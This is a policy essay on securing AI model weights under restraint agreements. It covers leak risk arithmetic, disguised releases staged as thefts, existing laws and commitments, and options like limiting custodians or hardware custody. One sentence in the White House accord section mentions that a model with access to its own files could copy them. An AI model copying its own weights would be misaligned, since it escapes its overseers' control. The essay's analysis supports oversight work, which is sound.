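A developer that promises only not to publish its weights keeps that promise even if it leaves them on a badly protected server, so it is not a holdout. Whether people should still treat it as one depends on whether they judge a developer by its intentions or by what happened.

The case for judging developers by their intentions is that a developer whose weights are stolen is the victim of a crime. No developer can yet count on keeping out a leading state's hackers, so if every theft counted as a breach of the agreement, cautious companies would refuse to sign. Companies that did sign would have a reason to hide thefts, and other developers would learn less about how thieves get in.

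The case for judging a commitment by outcomes is that the public ends up with the same model whether it leaks or is released on purpose. A developer with a 20% yearly chance of a leak adds as much to holdout risk as one with a 20% yearly chance of publishing on purpose. Security is also partly a choice, since a company decides how much to spend on it and how many people may hold a copy. Outsiders can see that a model is on a download site but not what its developer intended.

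Whether a developer's weights leak depends partly on luck, though. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 0.5% yearly chance of a leak, and half are careless and have a 10% chance. If a developer's weights leak, there is a 95% chance that it was careless. But nine in ten careless developers have no leak that year, and 47% of the developers with no leak are careless. An agreement enforced only after leaks would miss most careless developers in any given year.

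It makes more sense to judge a developer by its precautions than by whether its weights leak. A developer that skips the agreed precautions should count as a holdout even if nothing has leaked yet, and one that takes them all but loses its weights to an intelligence service should not. The parties would have to agree on the precautions beforehand, or they would argue after every leak about what reasonable care meant. This standard does not settle whether a developer is at fault for creating the weights at all if it takes every available precaution but knows they would not stop the most likely thief.

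### Do leaks make restraint pointless?

Some people think leaks are a reason to drop restraint altogether. The argument goes like this:

1. Any developer that holds weights has some chance of losing them each year.
2. With enough developers and enough years, a leak is almost certain.
3. One leaked copy gives the capability to everyone who can run it.
4. Until the leak, withholding the model denies its benefits to the public.
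5. Withholding therefore has a cost and achieves nothing, so developers might as well publish.

*The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, from the investment firm Foundation Capital, comes close to this position. It favours open weights partly because closed models can also be breached, and says that "the cat is out of the bag". The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* makes the related argument that foreign open models will stay available whatever the United States does to its own developers. That argument would hold even if no weights ever leaked, because it rests on foreign developers' decisions to publish.

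Even if a leak will happen eventually, withholding weights can still give defenders time to prepare. If five developers each had a 2% chance of a leak per year, there would be a leak about once in ten years. If open models caught up with the withheld ones after four months, the chance of a leak from any of the five before then would be only 3.3%. Publishing the weights would make the model public immediately, and defenders would lose that time.

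A supporter of the argument can reply that the real risk may be much higher than 2%. If each of the five had a 50% chance of a leak per year, at least one would leak within the year 97% of the time, and the average wait would be under four months. Restraint would then achieve little. But a developer that believed this would still have better choices than publishing. It could improve its security, filter dangerous material out of the training data as if release were certain, or not train the model.

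Secret theft makes the argument harder to answer. If a foreign intelligence service already has a model, withholding it from the public keeps it from hospitals and banks but not from one of the most capable attackers. Publishing the model would give it to everyone, including criminals, whom the intelligence service has no reason to supply. A developer can instead give defenders access to the official version, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

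The strength of the argument therefore depends on how soon a leak would come and how long defenders need. Estimates of leak risk are so poor that nobody can be confident leaks are frequent enough to make restraint useless.

### Should an agreement cover security?

The opposite conclusion starts from the same fact, that weights can get out without a decision to release them:

1. A restraint agreement is meant to keep a capability from becoming public.
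2. A leak defeats this aim as completely as publication does.
3. Developers can make leaks much less likely.
4. Left to themselves, they will spend too little on this, because much of the harm from a leak falls on other people.
5. The agreement should therefore bind them on security as well as publication.

Google DeepMind takes a similar view in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. The framework recommends security levels for the whole industry and warns that the company's own protection may do little for society unless other developers with comparable models match it. Those developers have a competitive reason not to, since security work can slow a company down.

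One objection is that a security clause makes the agreement more expensive to join. Suppose the clause cuts each of five developers' yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%, which lowers the yearly chance of at least one leak from 9.6% to 4.9%. Now suppose one developer leaves because it won't pay for the security, and its chance of a leak stays at 2%. If it also has more than about a 4% yearly chance of publishing its model, a model is more likely to become public than it was without the clause. Governments or richer companies could share the cost, and the strictest requirements could apply only to the most dangerous models. These changes would make it easier to stay, but some developers may still leave.

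Another objection is that somebody has to check a company's security, and an inspector who learns how the company protects its weights also learns how to steal them. Rivals will not want each other's staff inspecting them. Within a single country, one solution is for developers to report to a regulator in confidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers send regulators the details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, including how many people have each level of access to the model, because a public version could help a malicious employee evade those defences. A Chinese developer is unlikely to send such a document to an American regulator, or an American developer to a Chinese one, so an international agreement would need inspectors whom both sides trust.

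Security rules can also become a formality, because a company can meet every listed requirement and still have gaps. An agreement could instead name the attackers a developer must withstand and require that professional testers try to break in. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-tier testing of this kind second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the paper discloses that they could benefit. RAND sent the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

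The argument holds despite these objections, but they are reasons to keep the security clause short and testable, and to apply it to few models.

### The price of strict security

Defenders of open weights often accept that security can work but object to what it does to everybody outside:

1. Strict security works by limiting who can reach the weights.
2. The people who keep access mostly work for a few companies and governments.
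3. Outsiders find faults that insiders overlook or have reason to hide.
4. Customers come to depend on a handful of providers, and a failure at one of them affects a great many people.
5. Strict security therefore has a price that openness avoids.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights, argues that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 companies as signatories when the letter appeared on 24 July, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Cybersecurity Dive also reported that 37 companies, some of them signatories, launched an Open Secure AI Alliance the Monday after the letter appeared.

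People without a product to sell make the argument too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* points out that only people within the company examine the inner workings of a closed model. Delaney and colleagues do not argue for open weights, but they warn that a model a company uses only internally may never get the outside testing that comes with a launch. They also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, which would widen the gap between the models that exist and those outsiders can examine.

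Amodei disputed parts of the letter in a reply that Anthropic (2026) published days later. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but did not accept that wide access to a capability necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

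The letter's point about breaches is also a reason for closed developers to improve their security. Its signatories accept that nobody can control open weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Developers can reduce the drawbacks of withholding weights by letting outside researchers examine a model's internal calculations on the developer's own machines, under supervision. This would recover much of the benefit of outside testing, but researchers would need the developer's permission, and customers would still depend on the same few providers.

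Both sides also have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services that run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But the two sides agree on a lot. OpenAI and Google signed the letter and keep their strongest models closed, so signing did not commit anyone to release every model. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban.

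A commitment to withhold only a few dangerous models would therefore avoid most of the drawbacks that the signatories describe. The dispute would then be over who decides which models are too dangerous. Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests would work only if they were global and the Chinese government took part.

### A release disguised as a leak

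If an agreement punishes publication but excuses leaks, a party that wants to publish its weights can have someone upload them from an anonymous account and then claim they were stolen. Some people suspected Mistral of this kind of deniable release over miqu, although the evidence favours a real leak.

A company that promised not to release its weights could still get them published without telling a direct lie. It could give complete copies to many careless partners and wait for one to leak them. Investigators would find no order to publish because nobody would have needed to give one. Meta had made no such promise when it sent LLaMA to thousands of researchers, but a company that had could share its weights as widely and call the result a leak.

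A company might stage a leak of its own weights to undercut a competitor's paid product, for example, or to please a government that wants the technology to spread. It would lose sales and look incompetent, so most commercial developers would find this unattractive. It would appeal more to a company that was behind its rivals and sold something other than the model.

**Access logs** record which accounts opened or copied the weights. They could show an unfamiliar login followed by a large transfer, as one would expect in a theft. But the company controls its logs and could alter them, or stage the login itself. If an outside body received the records as the system created them, the company could not rewrite them later. Even then, a thief using an employee's password would look the same in the logs as that employee following instructions.

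**Weight fingerprints** can identify which recipient's copy became public, but the developer made all the marked copies, so it could publish a customer's copy and blame the customer. Cryptographers have designed schemes for ordinary digital goods in which the seller never sees the buyer's finished copy. These would prevent such framing, but they would be difficult to use for a model of several terabytes. A developer could also publish an unmarked copy and say that a thief removed the mark.

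Outside audits can establish before any leak whether the company's defences are sound. If auditors found that five people could reach the weights and that every transfer needed two approvals, a claim that a stranger stole them would be harder to believe. But an audit covers only the days when the auditors were there, and they are unlikely to witness a private decision to let the weights leak.

**Incident reports** commit the company to an early account of the theft. If it must tell a regulator within days when and how the theft happened, later evidence can contradict that account, and a false statement can itself be an offence. But a company that planned the release would have prepared its report in advance, and an honest company may know little in the first few days and get details wrong.

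The company's later behavior is also evidence. A real victim usually tries to have copies removed and cooperates with the police, though Mistral left miqu online. Employees may also disclose what happened, so whistleblower protections would help.

Even good evidence may not settle whether a company released its weights on purpose. Suppose that 10% of apparent leaks are disguised releases, and that complete logs survive in 70% of real leaks but only 20% of disguised releases. If complete logs are missing, the chance that the company released the weights on purpose rises from 10% to 23%, which is grounds for suspicion but not enough to convict anyone fairly.

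An agreement can discourage developers from disguising a release as a leak by making it a breach to lose the logs. It could also treat any leak as the developer's responsibility unless the developer can produce the records it promised to keep. Suppose the penalty for a deliberate release is 100, and investigators catch one disguised release in ten. If unexplained leaks go unpunished, a developer that disguises a release faces an average penalty of 10. If an unexplained leak brings a penalty of 40, the average rises to 46. Honest developers with poor records would be penalized too, which would give them a reason to keep better ones.

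### What existing rules require

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. The law applies in full to companies that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a lie about a leak.

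The main gap is that the company writes its own plan. Delaney and colleagues note that there is "no minimum standard" for it, so a company can limit its obligations under the plan by promising little. They say a company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if the incident could soon kill or seriously injure somebody. But the law counts a theft of weights as such an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company need not tell the state about a theft that has caused neither. The public gets only anonymised summaries of the incidents that companies do report.

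**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's, so it has the same gap on minimum standards. Its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours.

**The European Union** imposes the strictest duties. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to comply. Signatories must state which attackers they intend to keep out, including outsiders who do not work for a state, and must "protect against insider threats". They must also give the EU's AI Office "a description of all security mitigations implemented".

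Under the code, signatories must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights, even if nobody was hurt. A model is exempt from the security duties if at least one openly downloadable model is more capable. This fits the idea that one public copy is enough to make a model's capabilities widely available, since guarding a weaker model would then achieve little.

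The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets each company choose its own security goal and does not require protection against leading states. Signing is optional, and Meta declined. Companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, which requires "adequate" security but does not define it numerically.

**The Seoul commitments** of May 2024 are voluntary. The first sixteen companies to sign, including Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The text does not specify how much protection is enough or require companies to tell anyone about a theft.

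**Developers' own frameworks** can be more specific. Google DeepMind's framework specifies RAND security levels for particular dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's, as quoted by Delaney and colleagues, calls for safeguards that withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". However, companies can change their own frameworks. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. California's SB 53 makes published frameworks enforceable, but a company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

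The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is mostly about how models behave. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies should ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each company should also have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to check its controls.

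None of these duties mentions people who steal weights. Auditors might look at weight security anyway, particularly since a model with access to its own files could copy them, but the accord does not tell them to. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that it may still have legal consequences. The Securities and Exchange Commission could act against a listed company that departed from its public commitments if the departure amounted to a material misrepresentation.

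The details may come soon. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Those standards would be a natural place for a rule about weights.

Under a voluntary review scheme that the US government has not published, companies can submit new models for testing for up to 30 days. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), submitted models reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the companies' own employees would have limited access. These protections appear to apply only during the review, but a thief can take the weights before or after it.

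| | Status | Must a company report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Measurable level of security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Law | No | No, the company describes its own practices |
| **RAISE Act** | Law from January 2027 | Probably not, given its similarity to SB 53 | No |
| **EU AI Act and code** | Law, with an optional code for complying | Yes, within five days for signatories | No, the company sets its own goal |
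| **Seoul commitments** | Voluntary | No | No |
| **White House accord** | Voluntary | No | Not yet |

These laws would not have applied to the best-known leaks. Meta and Mistral trained LLaMA and miqu with far less computation than the thresholds in California, New York or the EU. Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, would have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but not California's.

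No international instrument appears to set a minimum level of security for weights. The EU's rules come closest, because they bind companies in 27 countries and foreign companies that sell there. The Seoul commitments cover companies from several continents but let each company decide how well to protect its weights. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material obliges its member states to protect nuclear material against theft and to make stealing it a crime. A similar treaty for weights could require states to supervise developers on their territory without making the states reveal the details to one another.

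### What else could an agreement do?

The simplest clause to write would limit the number of custodians, the organisations that hold the weights. It could forbid developers to give customers copies of certain models and require them to list every organisation that can access the weights. If each custodian has a 0.5% chance of a leak each year, cutting the number from ten to three lowers the developer's yearly chance from 4.9% to 1.5%. The clause would have blocked the routes by which LLaMA and miqu leaked. It would not protect the remaining copies, and customers who need to keep their data on their own machines would have to use a weaker model.

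Developers could share a security standard by agreeing to reach a given RAND level before they train a model of a given capability. SL3 would be a reasonable start for preventing public leaks, since it is meant to stop most of the people likely to post a model online. Developers could also warn each other about attacks. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked sharing threat information and incident reports second among all priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. If a shared standard includes a flawed measure, though, one attack could work against every developer that adopts it.

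**Government help.** The same experts ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance. Governments can threaten retaliation, share secret intelligence with companies, help to vet staff, and pay for protection that no company could justify commercially. But a state may not be deterred if it expects that the theft won't be traced to it. Closer ties with one government would also worry foreign customers and concentrate power further.

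**Hardware custody of weights.** *AI Security Priorities* lists a tamper-proof module for weights as something engineers still need to develop. The weights would exist in readable form only inside sealed hardware, which would take in requests, return answers, and destroy its keys if somebody opened it. Banks already protect encryption keys in a similar way, but a key is tiny, and a frontier model has to run across many chips at high speed.

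A module could also make deniable release much harder. If the developer and an independent body each held half of the key, neither could extract the weights alone. The protection would have to begin during training, because the module couldn't protect copies made before the weights entered it. The arrangement would slow researchers who need to alter the weights, and everyone would have to trust the maker of the hardware.

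A developer can choose not to train a model, since nobody can steal weights that don't exist. The Seoul signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. A developer could apply this to security and postpone training until its defences are ready. Anthropic took a limited step in that direction when it delayed pretraining its next model, partly to improve the security around its weights. The drawback is that everyone loses the model's benefits, and if only one developer waits, a less careful one may train an equivalent model.

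An agreement among all developers would avoid that problem, but it would be hard to verify. Amodei warns in his reply to the letter that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret for its own forces. Detecting such a project would probably require monitoring large collections of chips, which is a bigger undertaking than auditing a company's security.

| Option | What it mainly prevents | What it leaves | Main cost |
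|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer custodians** | Leaks by customers, partners and hosts | Thefts from the remaining holders | Customers can't run the model themselves |
| **Shared standard** | Leaks by criminals, careless staff and lone insiders | Determined operations by leading states | Money, slower research and regular inspections |
| **Government help** | Some thefts by states | States that expect to stay hidden | More government influence over developers |
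| **Hardware custody** | Copying by almost anyone, including the developer | Flaws in the hardware and copies made earlier | New technology that nobody has yet proved at this scale |
| **Not training** | Any leak of that model | Other developers' models | The model's benefits |

Developers could adopt the first two now, and these would deal with the people who have posted models online. Neither would be enough for a model so dangerous that a single theft by a state would be a disaster. For that model, a developer would have to commit not to start training until its security could withstand states, and no developer has yet shown it can provide such security.
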